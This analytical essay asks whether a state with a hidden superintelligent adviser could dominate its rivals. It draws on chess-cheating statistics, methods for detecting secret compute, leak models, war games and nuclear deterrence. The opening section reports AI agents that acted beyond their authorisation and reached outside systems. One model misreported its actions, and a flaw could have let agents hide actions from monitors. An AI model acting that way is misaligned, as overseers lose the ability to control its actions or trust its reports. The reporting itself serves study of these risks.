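Companies that let agents act also had to deal with the consequences. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. In September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system issued an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

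That month OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model had sometimes continued without permission and misreported what it had done. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

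Victims don't always notice such intrusions. Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes cases in which agents under test read confidential records, and the firms learned of it only from the AI companies. The public record is also slow and incomplete. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

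It isn't clear that newer agents are more dependable. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both could be true, because a model may behave better in most situations and worse in a few dangerous ones.

These setbacks were short compared with the 90 weeks a cabinet could lose by insisting on understanding every step. The two pauses add up to 25 days. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

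The same kind of incident could harm a state much more than a company. OpenAI could apologise, tighten its security and go on raising money. If a government's agents attacked a neutral country without orders, that country might join the government's enemies, and pausing the agents afterwards wouldn't make it neutral again. An advised state faces less of this risk because a person has to carry out each attack, though officers also misread orders and fire at the wrong targets.

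### When both sides have equal intelligence

If both sides have the same AI, the advised actor cannot make up for its rival's speed with better plans. The rival can leave alliances and war aims to its ministers, who get equally good advice, and use agents for everything urgent. It should then do about as well as the advised actor in slow contests and better in fast ones.

Only dependability could reverse this. Suppose a bid for domination has a 40 per cent chance of success with agents, before counting the risk of a ruinous incident, and a 20 per cent chance with advice alone. If r is the yearly risk that the agents ruin the bid, the two approaches are equally good over two years when

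0.4 × (1 − r)² = 0.2.

This gives r ≈ 0.29, so advice would be the better choice only if the agents had at least a roughly 29 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster. The starting figures are invented, but they show that an occasional embarrassing incident isn't enough to favour advice. If agents raised the chance of success only from 20 to 25 per cent, a yearly risk of about 11 per cent would be enough.

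Dependability matters more to an actor that mainly wants to avoid losing. A secure country might reasonably forbid its agents to start attacks while letting them defend its networks. This would depart from the advice-only condition, but only in the contests where people are slowest.

### When only the advised actor has a superintelligence

The state in the example has a much better adviser than anyone else, while its rivals can run only ordinary agents. Its better judgement could outweigh their speed if a few slow decisions settle the contest and the rivals' agents and ministers make those decisions badly. A few well-timed moves from a superhuman program made a weak chess player much stronger, and a well-chosen weapon or alliance might help the state as much if its officials keep the adviser informed.

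Good design could also protect the state in contests where it is too slow to fight back. Suppose a rival's agents make 10,000 independent attempts to enter a network, and each has a one in a thousand chance of working. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If the adviser's changes reduce the chance for each attempt to one in a million, the rival has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting in. The rival could raise that to about 63 per cent by making a million attempts. The state's technicians also have to make the changes on every old computer that matters, because a single neglected ministry could let the attackers in.

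The rivals' agents will improve while the technicians work. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued for two years, the rivals' agents could complete tasks about 34 times as long. AISI doesn't treat the trend as a forecast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded it. AI also already does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. Even rivals without an advanced AI industry would benefit, because a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the best systems on AISI's cyber tests.

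The adviser's superiority must therefore produce results before the rivals' agents become good enough or do serious damage. A state that wants only to be left alone can disconnect its most important systems and concentrate on diplomacy, but one that wants to dominate its rivals must eventually confront them, and they can respond quickly to a slow campaign. If their agents shut down the state's power stations in the first week of a crisis, an alliance that would have won the war in a year may never form.

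## Detecting a hidden adviser

Rivals can't respond to the state's campaign until they notice it. Until then, they may go on signing its treaties and selling it machine tools. But hiding the adviser limits how much the state can gain from it, because the state can't take advice on everything, share the answers with everyone who could use them, or build whatever the adviser recommends.

### How statisticians catch chess cheats

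A chess player with a hidden phone can get superhuman advice, and many players do. Keren reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. To detect such help, the international chess federation, FIDE, relies on a statistical test designed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo.

The test compares a player's moves with a baseline, which is what someone with the same rating would normally play. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, says that a player rated near 2100 chooses the same move as the program Stockfish about 50 times in 100. The figure varies surprisingly little, from 39 per cent at a rating of 1400 to 61 per cent at 2800. Because some positions have an obvious best move, the full test estimates the chance rᵢ of a match separately for each position i. If the player matches the program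 M times, the score is

z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

If a player has a 50 per cent chance of matching a chess engine's choice on each of 100 moves, the expected number of matches is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who matches 70 times therefore has a z-score of (70 − 50)/5, or 4. An honest player would score that high about once in 31,574 attempts, according to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022).

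The odds that a player with a z of 4 cheated depend on how common cheating is, so they aren't simply 31,573 to 1. Regan thinks that only one in 5,000 to 10,000 players cheats in in-person games. If the rate is one in 10,000, the odds are only about three to one. Online, where he puts the rate at one in 50 to 100, they are at least 300 to one. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players a year should reach a z of 4 by luck. Regan treats 2.5 as the lowest score that adds much to other evidence, and 5 as the point where statistics alone might justify a verdict.

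Regan's system sometimes flags honest players and sometimes misses cheats. Oxera's *Computer move?* describes a 2015 study by David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro, who examined 120,000 games played before 2005, when cheating with a program was nearly impossible. Regan's method would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. Young players who improve faster than their ratings can also look like cheats. Regan says he accepted a test that is less sensitive to cheating in return for one that is robust and easy to explain. Time reports that the grandmaster Fabiano Caruana claims the system missed one cheat.

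### Sixteen wins out of twenty

Rival governments could use the same reasoning on the state's gambles, such as a risky trade deal or a sudden change of alliance. Suppose such gambles normally succeed half the time and the state wins 16 of 20. Luck alone would produce 16 or more wins about 0.6 per cent of the time (6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences). But if the rivals are watching 200 states, companies and factions, they should expect about one to do this well by luck.

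Now suppose the rivals know that one of the 200 actors has an adviser that raises its success rate to 80 per cent, but don't know which. Sixteen wins in twenty are about 47 times as likely with the adviser as without it (1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴). Each actor starts with a 1 in 200 chance of being the advised one, so this record raises the state's chance to only 19 per cent. A longer record with the same success rate would be much stronger evidence.

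| Record | Chance of doing at least this well by luck | Lucky actors expected among 200 | Chance that this actor has the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 11 | 3% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 19% |
| 24 of 30 | 0.07% | 0.1 | 62% |
| 32 of 40 | 0.009% | 0.02 | 92% |

The blog post *Chess cheating* (2022) makes a similar point about players, that a whole career gives more information even if one game can't prove anything. The state's rivals may not have time to wait for that much evidence. If the state takes ten large gambles a year, it will have taken twenty by the end of its two-year lead, and its z will be about 2.7. At the same success rate, z would reach 5 only after about 70 gambles, which would take seven years.

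Governments also have no ratings, so nobody knows the right baseline. Competent governments might win 60 per cent of such gambles because they attempt only those they expect to win. In that case, each would have about a 5 per cent chance of winning 16 or more by luck, and about ten of the 200 actors would do so. The gambles aren't independent either, since one success can make the next easier. Regan lowers his scores by 10 to 15 per cent because moves in the same game are related, and a political test would presumably need a much larger correction.

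Surprising choices can make up for a short record. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) measures a player's strength by the quality of the moves, not the results, using a program far stronger than any human to evaluate each move. The state's rivals have no such program for evaluating its decisions, so they may mistake a brilliant one for a blunder. They can still ask how often an ordinary government would have made the same decision. Suppose two of the twenty gambles were so odd that an advised government was five times as likely as an ordinary one to try each of them. Each gamble multiplies the odds that this state has the adviser by five, so together they raise the probability from 19 to 86 per cent.

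That calculation is fair only if the analysts decided beforehand what would count as odd. Anyone who looks through a successful government's record will find something odd in it. Regan gives the example of a high-scoring player who wears green sneakers, which are unusual but have nothing to do with cheating.

The timing of successes may also help reveal a hidden adviser. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, point out that Regan's score depends on how many good moves a player finds, not on where in the game they come. Honest players usually do worse as positions get harder, but a player with help may do best just after the hardest ones. Turk and Polson built a test for this pattern and ran it on simulated games, updating the result after each one. It raised no false alarms in 400 honest matches and caught 98 per cent of heavily assisted players within 60 games, typically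 after 14. A government that manages its pensions badly but handles every crisis superbly would show a similar pattern. But it may just have a good crisis team, and no government goes through 14 crises in two years.

### What rare use costs

Turk and Polson also varied the amount of help. In simulated matches of 40 games, with 40 moves analysed in each, their test almost never caught players who had help on five or fewer moves a game. It caught 15 per cent of those with help on eight moves, 79 per cent of those with help on twelve, and all of those with help on twenty. Because the players were simulated, the exact figures may not carry over even to real chess, but any test based on results will detect occasional help less reliably than frequent help.

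Occasional advice also helps less. The state expects to win 16 of the twenty gambles with advice on all of them, 11.5 with advice on only five, and 10 with none. An unadvised actor wins 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so the rivals would see nothing unusual if the state took advice on only five, but it would give up three-quarters of the gain from full advice.

The loss is smaller if some gambles matter much more than others. Suppose five of them are worth 6 units each and the other fifteen are worth 2 units each. The state expects 30 units without advice, 48 with advice on everything, and 39 with advice on only the five large ones, so a quarter of the consultations gives half the gain. Observers who know which five matter gain little from watching only those, because a state without advice would win at least four of the five by luck about 19 per cent of the time. Keren's chess experiments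 with one to four well-timed moves also suggest that advice can be concentrated on a few important decisions.

A few uses of the adviser could therefore be enough when a handful of decisions settle the contest, their effects last, and ordinary staff can do the rest. Choosing which weapon to develop is one such decision, and choosing an ally may be another. Much of what an adviser could do for the state doesn't meet these conditions. Tripling output, for example, would require constant advice to thousands of workplaces, and doing it in two years would mean growth of about 73 per cent a year, which foreign economists would not attribute to luck.

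A state's bid for dominance must eventually become visible, even if the advice behind it stays secret. Shipyards expand, soldiers train with new equipment, and neighbours sign treaties they would have refused a year earlier. Rivals also won't give way to the state until they know about its strength. But they may find out too late, as Japan's government did when an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

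### Computing sites, chips and staff

Rivals can look directly for the hardware that runs the adviser. Several researchers have studied whether governments could find a secret AI project, usually to see whether a treaty limiting AI could be enforced. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that searchers could find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, if nobody was trying to hide the sites. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

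Purchase records help too. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though it had located the sites of only about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

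Other methods could fill some of the gaps. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which analysts might notice in electricity grid records. They also recommend spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add suppliers' records, news reports and inspections, but expect a well-hidden site with strong security to be hard to detect with any of these methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that no single method is sufficient to detect underwater sites, but that several together make hiding them much harder.

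Most of these proposals assume an agreement under which states declare their chips and admit inspectors. The rivals here have no such agreement, and a large data centre is not suspicious by itself. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. A satellite can show that a building is full of computers, but not whether they are running a superintelligence or a video service. Training an advanced AI also generally needs much more hardware than answering one cabinet's questions, so a search is more likely to detect the adviser while it is being built than while it is being used. The search might also reveal an attempt to train an autonomous agent.

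The people working on a hidden adviser can leave traces as well. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, more than three years before the first test. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so an observer would learn less from silence today, but might learn more from a sudden move of well-known researchers into a government ministry.

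### Leaks

Somebody who knows about the adviser may simply talk. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modelled how quickly this happens. If N people share a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that were exposed, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The NSA case gave his lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year. A scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI gave his highest, about 245 in a million. The table applies both values to the state's two-year lead.

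| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest leak rate | Chance of exposure at the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 84% |
| 50,000 | 31% | 86% |

The columns differ too widely for the model to settle much. Its estimates come from three secrets that all came out, and leaving out the secrets that people kept makes leaks look more likely than they are. On the other hand, Grimes counted all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 employees as sharing its secret. Far fewer probably knew, so each of them was more likely to talk than his figure implies. Critics also found that in versions of the model where members of the group die over time, the chance that the secret has already come out can fall, which is impossible. The formula also allows for at most one expected leak a year, so the chance of a leak within two years can't exceed 86 per cent,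 however many people know.

Bletchley Park, where Britain read Germany's coded messages in the Second World War, is a well-known counterexample. Nearly 10,000 people worked there at its peak, and the public learned the secret only in the 1970s. Even at the lowest leak rate, the formula estimates about a 70 per cent chance that 10,000 people would expose a secret within 30 years. But the Soviet government knew much earlier, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, was passing it decoded messages. Grimes modelled public exposure, whereas the state needs to keep its secret from foreign intelligence services, which recruit people and don't announce what they learn.

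Keeping the group small therefore limits how much the adviser can help. A cabinet that tells only 100 people can consult the adviser on strategy, but it can't give every shipyard manager a superhuman assistant. It could send out instructions without saying where they came from, as the Manhattan Project gave most of its workers tasks without telling them about the bomb. But workers who don't know the source can't ask it questions, and they may wonder why head office's technical advice has suddenly improved.

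### Luck, spies or an adviser

Even rivals who are sure that something is wrong may blame the wrong cause. The German navy investigated its submarine losses several times during the Second World War. Each time it wrongly concluded that its codes were secure, and it blamed radar, radio direction-finding and spies instead. Rivals of the advised state could likewise attribute its success to other causes, such as spies or a talented foreign minister.

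They could also suspect an adviser that doesn't exist. During the 2006 world chess championship, the manager of one finalist, Veselin Topalov, published statistical accusations against the other, Vladimir Kramnik, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating* (2022). Nobody proved them. In 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, quit a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating more often and more recently than he had admitted. Regan found no evidence of cheating in that game. A lawsuit followed and ended in a settlement, so no court decided the matter. A government that wrongly suspected a hidden adviser could attack a country that had merely been lucky.

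*Cheating at Chess* (2013), a post on a security blog, asks what statistical evidence is worth when nothing else supports it. It discusses a player whose moves matched a program's almost perfectly, though nobody knew how he could be receiving them. Regan addresses this problem by combining different kinds of evidence. Two independent signals with a z of 3.5 each give a joint score of (3.5 + 3.5)/√2, or 4.95, which would arise by chance about once in 2.7 million trials. Regan considers even a z of 2.5 convincing if an arbiter finds a phone on the player, because hardly any honest player carries one during a game. A data centre is much weaker evidence that a state has a hidden adviser, because many honest governments and firms have one.

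The pattern of a state's successes may help rivals work out what caused them. A spy can reveal another country's plans but can't supply an engine that no country has designed. A gifted minister usually excels in one field. If a mid-sized state produced a quieter submarine, a better vaccine and three unexpected treaties in the same year, a hidden adviser would explain all of them. Good luck and a well-run government might explain them too, but less easily.

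### How early the warnings come

The signals differ in when they appear during the state's two years. These timings are rough guesses.

| Signal | When rivals might notice it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and a new computing site | Months or years before the adviser works | Commercial AI |
| Researchers moving or falling silent | Often before the adviser works | Any secret project |
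| A spy or defector | At any time, and more likely as more people know | A lie or a planted story |
| New treaties | Within weeks of signing | Ordinary diplomacy |
| New factories and larger forces | Months 6 to 12 | Ordinary rearmament |
| An unusual run of success | Month 24 or later | Luck, talent or spies |

Rivals who analyzed the state's gambles statistically would probably detect the adviser too late to matter, unless the choices were very strange or the rivals already had a short list of suspects. Construction gives more useful warning. A weapon that takes eighteen months to build must be under way by month 6. If rivals notice the work within three months, they have at least fifteen months to respond before the weapon is ready.

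Rivals can respond to new factories and larger forces without knowing about the adviser, but they may not think it worth the trouble. A country with one per cent of world output that expands its navy looks like a regional nuisance, and governments elsewhere might leave it to its neighbours. They would take its shipyards far more seriously if they knew a superintelligence had designed what was inside. They could be confident of this only if someone with access told them or gave them documents, so one well-placed defector in the first year might give them more useful warning than any satellite.

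## War games and expert assessments of a decisive lead

A government that hears from a defector about the state's adviser must quickly decide whether to believe the story and whether the lead could become permanent. Researchers have run war games in which officials face similar decisions, and strategists have written about how much military advantage a lead in AI would bring. Almost all of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Many of the writers assume that AGI would act by itself, so their conclusions may not hold for an AI that only answers questions.

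### Games with officials

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game at RAND, an American research organisation. Players had to recommend a course of action to the US president. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claimed that its system had crossed the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support.

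The game is one of a series, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. Ten to sixteen people play for two hours without preparation, while a facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 people a run, so Two Moonshots probably involved around 80. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former members of the US government, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

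The Two Moonshots players disagreed about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players' views of how much time remained depended on how they defined AGI, so some of them probably had different systems in mind when they disagreed.

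Later games covered other dangers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had fifteen to twenty senior officials play cabinet members in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. None of these games tested whether one side could use a superhuman adviser to dominate the others.

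A war game can show how people reason once they accept a scenario, but not whether the scenario is possible, because its designers have already assumed that it is. Even if all six groups had agreed that AGI would give China a permanent lead, their agreement would be evidence only of opinion in Washington. Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness".

What foreign governments believe still matters to the advised state, because its rivals will act on those beliefs. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players didn't know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible. They could hardly choose a response until they had decided whom to blame, because mobilising against China would have made it very hard to get China's help against a rogue AI. The advised state would gain time in the same way if rivals blamed the wrong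 country for its first moves.

### What the strategists assume

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told the US Senate about five problems AGI might cause. It might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power more slowly, teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, become an independent actor, or make the race to build it so tense that a war starts. Only the fourth problem requires an AI that acts by itself. The third, which Mitre calls the "malicious mentor", is pure advice, but it helps people cause destruction rather than gain dominance.

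His example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could win with a "splendid first cyber strike". An AI adviser could find many such holes if staff gave it the enemy's software. It could also write programs to exploit them, though programs that chose their own targets would be autonomous agents. Mitre introduced the subject by describing a model equivalent to a million excellent programmers, but a state with only an adviser would have to rely on its own technicians to launch the attack and deal with whatever went wrong.

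In a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts wanted to judge advanced AI by three abilities: automating much of research and development, operating autonomously for long periods, and shaping military or strategic outcomes. An AI that only gives advice clearly has only the third ability, though it could speed up the thinking part of research.

In February 2026 OpenAI published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with senior figures. Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people for speaking to them, including a former US national security adviser and three leaders of the Los Alamos laboratory. Nobody they spoke to was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought its military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces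 absorbed it. He compared a force that couldn't absorb it to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. This fits the field trials, in which people often failed to use good advice.

The study leaves open whether AI could bring a decisive advantage, but it describes one route that would suit an AI adviser. Some military moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. If a rival's staff can reliably think five decisions ahead and the adviser can think eight ahead, the adviser can set traps that spring at the seventh. Pruet and colleagues expect the leader's options to increase suddenly once it can see past the depth of a typical trap. The state needs only officers who can carry out all seven steps, not agents. However, the rival may upset the plan by doing something unexpected at step three, even if it never sees the trap.

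RAND's strategists also disagree about whether a lead would last. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives a dangerous race. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' new weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. That policy makes sense only if a country that comes second can survive and recover. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon to spread AI through national economies rather than a sprint to invent it. Sytsma's economic model allows for both temporary and lasting leads.

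### Four weapons out of 400

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest obstacle to domination. James Fearon, the political scientist who described the commitment problem, argues that AGI is unlikely to let its owner conquer a nuclear-armed country, and he means the argument to cover superintelligence as well. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for RAND and the research centre Perry World House.

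Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy the country's cities, so a country's safety depended on its size and allies. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an invader's cities even after losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An adviser that raised an attacker's output tenfold would not change that.

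According to Fearon, the owner of an AGI could escape this threat only by destroying a rival's weapons before the rival could use them or by stopping nearly all of them on the way. If the rival has 400 weapons, a strike that disables 99 per cent of them leaves four, which could kill millions of people. If the attacker has the same independent chance *p* of disabling each weapon, the chance of disabling all 400 is p⁴⁰⁰.

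| Chance of disabling each weapon | Weapons left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

Defences would help. If the strike disables 99 per cent of the weapons and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the rest, each weapon has a one in a thousand chance of getting through (third row), but the rival would still have a 33 per cent chance of hitting at least one target.

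Real failures aren't independent. Suppose the 400 weapons are on ten submarines with 40 each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. On average four weapons still survive, but the chance that none does rises from 2 per cent to about 90 per cent. If the attacker misses one submarine, the rival has 40 weapons left. One flaw in a command system might disable the whole force at once, and the outcome would then depend on whether that single attack worked.

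Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an actor that wants to dominate all its rivals must deal with every one that won't submit. If it had a 95 per cent chance of disarming each country, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of disarming all nine. It would also have to strike them all at once, because countries that survived a first attack would send their submarines to sea and scatter their launchers.

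Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and he can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance that they would. The cabinet would have to risk its own cities on a probability it couldn't check. A leader who trusted the adviser completely might accept that, but Fearon thinks few would judge the gain worth the risk.

Fearon's argument applies to conquest and to threats against a country's vital interests. The state might still seize a disputed island from a nuclear power that cared little about it. Nuclear weapons also can't stop a politician friendly to the state from winning an election. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he considers it fanciful that one could persuade most of a population of any view. The persuasion trials support him on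 that, since AI moved opinion by around ten points and most of the effect faded, but they provide no evidence about what an AI adviser could do with secret information about a particular leader.

### Submarines, launchers and command systems

A country hides part of its nuclear force so that an enemy can't destroy all of it in a first strike. Submarines stay underwater, and launchers on trucks keep moving. An AI that could find them would undo much of this protection, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

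The case for worrying is strongest at sea. Pruet and colleagues describe long-standing attempts to use AI to detect the faint magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull and to combine different kinds of signals. Better superconductors would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. AI is beginning to help search for them, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. If AI sped up progress in underwater sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress in the following decade, while navies kept building submarines designed for the old pace.

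At that speed, two years would bring twenty years of ordinary progress. An advised state would probably get much less. If people must still carry out experiments that take up 30% of research time, even instant thinking would make the work only 3.3 times as fast, and two years would bring less than seven years of ordinary progress.

Fearon expects the side that hides to keep its advantage. He relies partly on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that it may be impossible for any computer to combine readings from many sensors into one reliable picture, especially if the enemy uses decoys. Submarines could also move to places that hunters can't reach. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested Lake Superior for American boats and Lake Baikal for Russian ones. If missiles became useless, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's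 cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

A broader RAND study from January 2026 also supports the hider, at least as advice to the American armed forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends using AI for mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack, and "mission command", in which junior officers decide for themselves how to achieve an aim. An adviser could plan deception superbly. But mass favours large economies, and waiting for an adviser's detailed instructions is the opposite of mission command. In the study's model of a drone battle, 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones, according to ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*.

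Attacking the command system might be quicker than finding every weapon. If the order to fire can't reach the crews, the weapons are useless for a while. But the rival would repair the damage, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in the meantime. Countries already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks, and Fearon expects them to isolate it more strictly if the threat grows. They could also combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper.

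In each of these cases the adviser could provide a method, but people would have to build and use the equipment. The division below is a rough guess.

| Obstacle | What advice could supply | What people must build or do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | A better detector and a search plan | Lay sensors across oceans, and keep weapons within reach of every boat |
| Mobile launchers | Estimates of where crews are likely to hide | Operate satellites and hit each launcher before it moves |
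| Command systems | A hidden flaw and a program to exploit it | Get the program into isolated equipment, then strike before repairs |
| Missiles in flight | A better interceptor | Build, test and station hundreds of them |
| Smuggled bombs | The best places to search | Inspect ports, vehicles and warehouses |

The command system is the only one of these obstacles that might take little construction to overcome, so an adviser could help most there within two years. The others would be hard for the state to overcome in that time, and rivals would probably notice a country of its size laying sensors across the Pacific.

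The adviser could far more easily help the state get its own nuclear weapons, which would protect it against invasion but bring it no closer to dominating anyone else.

Bad advice about nuclear weapons could also start a war nobody wanted. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group of experts convened by RAND worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. The group also feared that countries would take drastic steps if they merely believed that AI had made their own weapons easier to find.

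### Once rivals know

The state's lead lasts only until rivals get something comparable, disable the adviser or ally against the state. Their easiest response may be to wait and copy. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, use espionage to collect the results and then try to put them to better use. Rivals of the advised state could do the same by stealing either the adviser or its answers, which are easier to smuggle out.

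Rivals may also make the same discoveries independently. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what a cabinet said, from secrets about the physical world, which anyone clever enough can find. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. It kept the method hidden for years, but outside researchers later found it too. A rival with a slightly weaker AI might rediscover the adviser's new detector within months, especially if it knew one was possible. The adviser could also work out some of its rivals' technical secrets without a spy.

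Sabotage is a more aggressive response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project, first by means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises great powers threatening preventive attacks and recommends mutual restraint and resilience.

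A rival is most tempted to attack when it expects to lose a lot of power suddenly, as in the dispute over the gas field. Pruet and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its capabilities, so even a state with a mediocre AI adviser might invite an attack by boasting about it.

Rivals could stop a state's autonomous agents by bombing the data centre that runs them, but a state that lost an adviser this way would keep every answer its staff had already printed, including weapon designs and plans for what to do after losing the adviser. It would lose the ability to ask what to do when those plans went wrong. Sabotage would therefore harm the state much more in the first months than in the second year.

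If rivals learn of the adviser in month 9 and then have a 5 per cent chance each month of stealing or disabling it, the chance that the lead survives the remaining 15 months is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. The state could raise that figure with better guards and a second hidden site, and an alliance of rivals could lower it by sharing intelligence.

### How far to trust the experts

A fairly small group of people produced these assessments. Mitre co-edited the collection to which Fearon and Mueller contributed, and Mueller also co-wrote the Rideout strategy. The 18 people whom OpenAI's staff interviewed include Michael Horowitz, another of the collection's editors, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and OpenAI's own chief economist. If several of these works agree, that may partly reflect conversations among the same colleagues.

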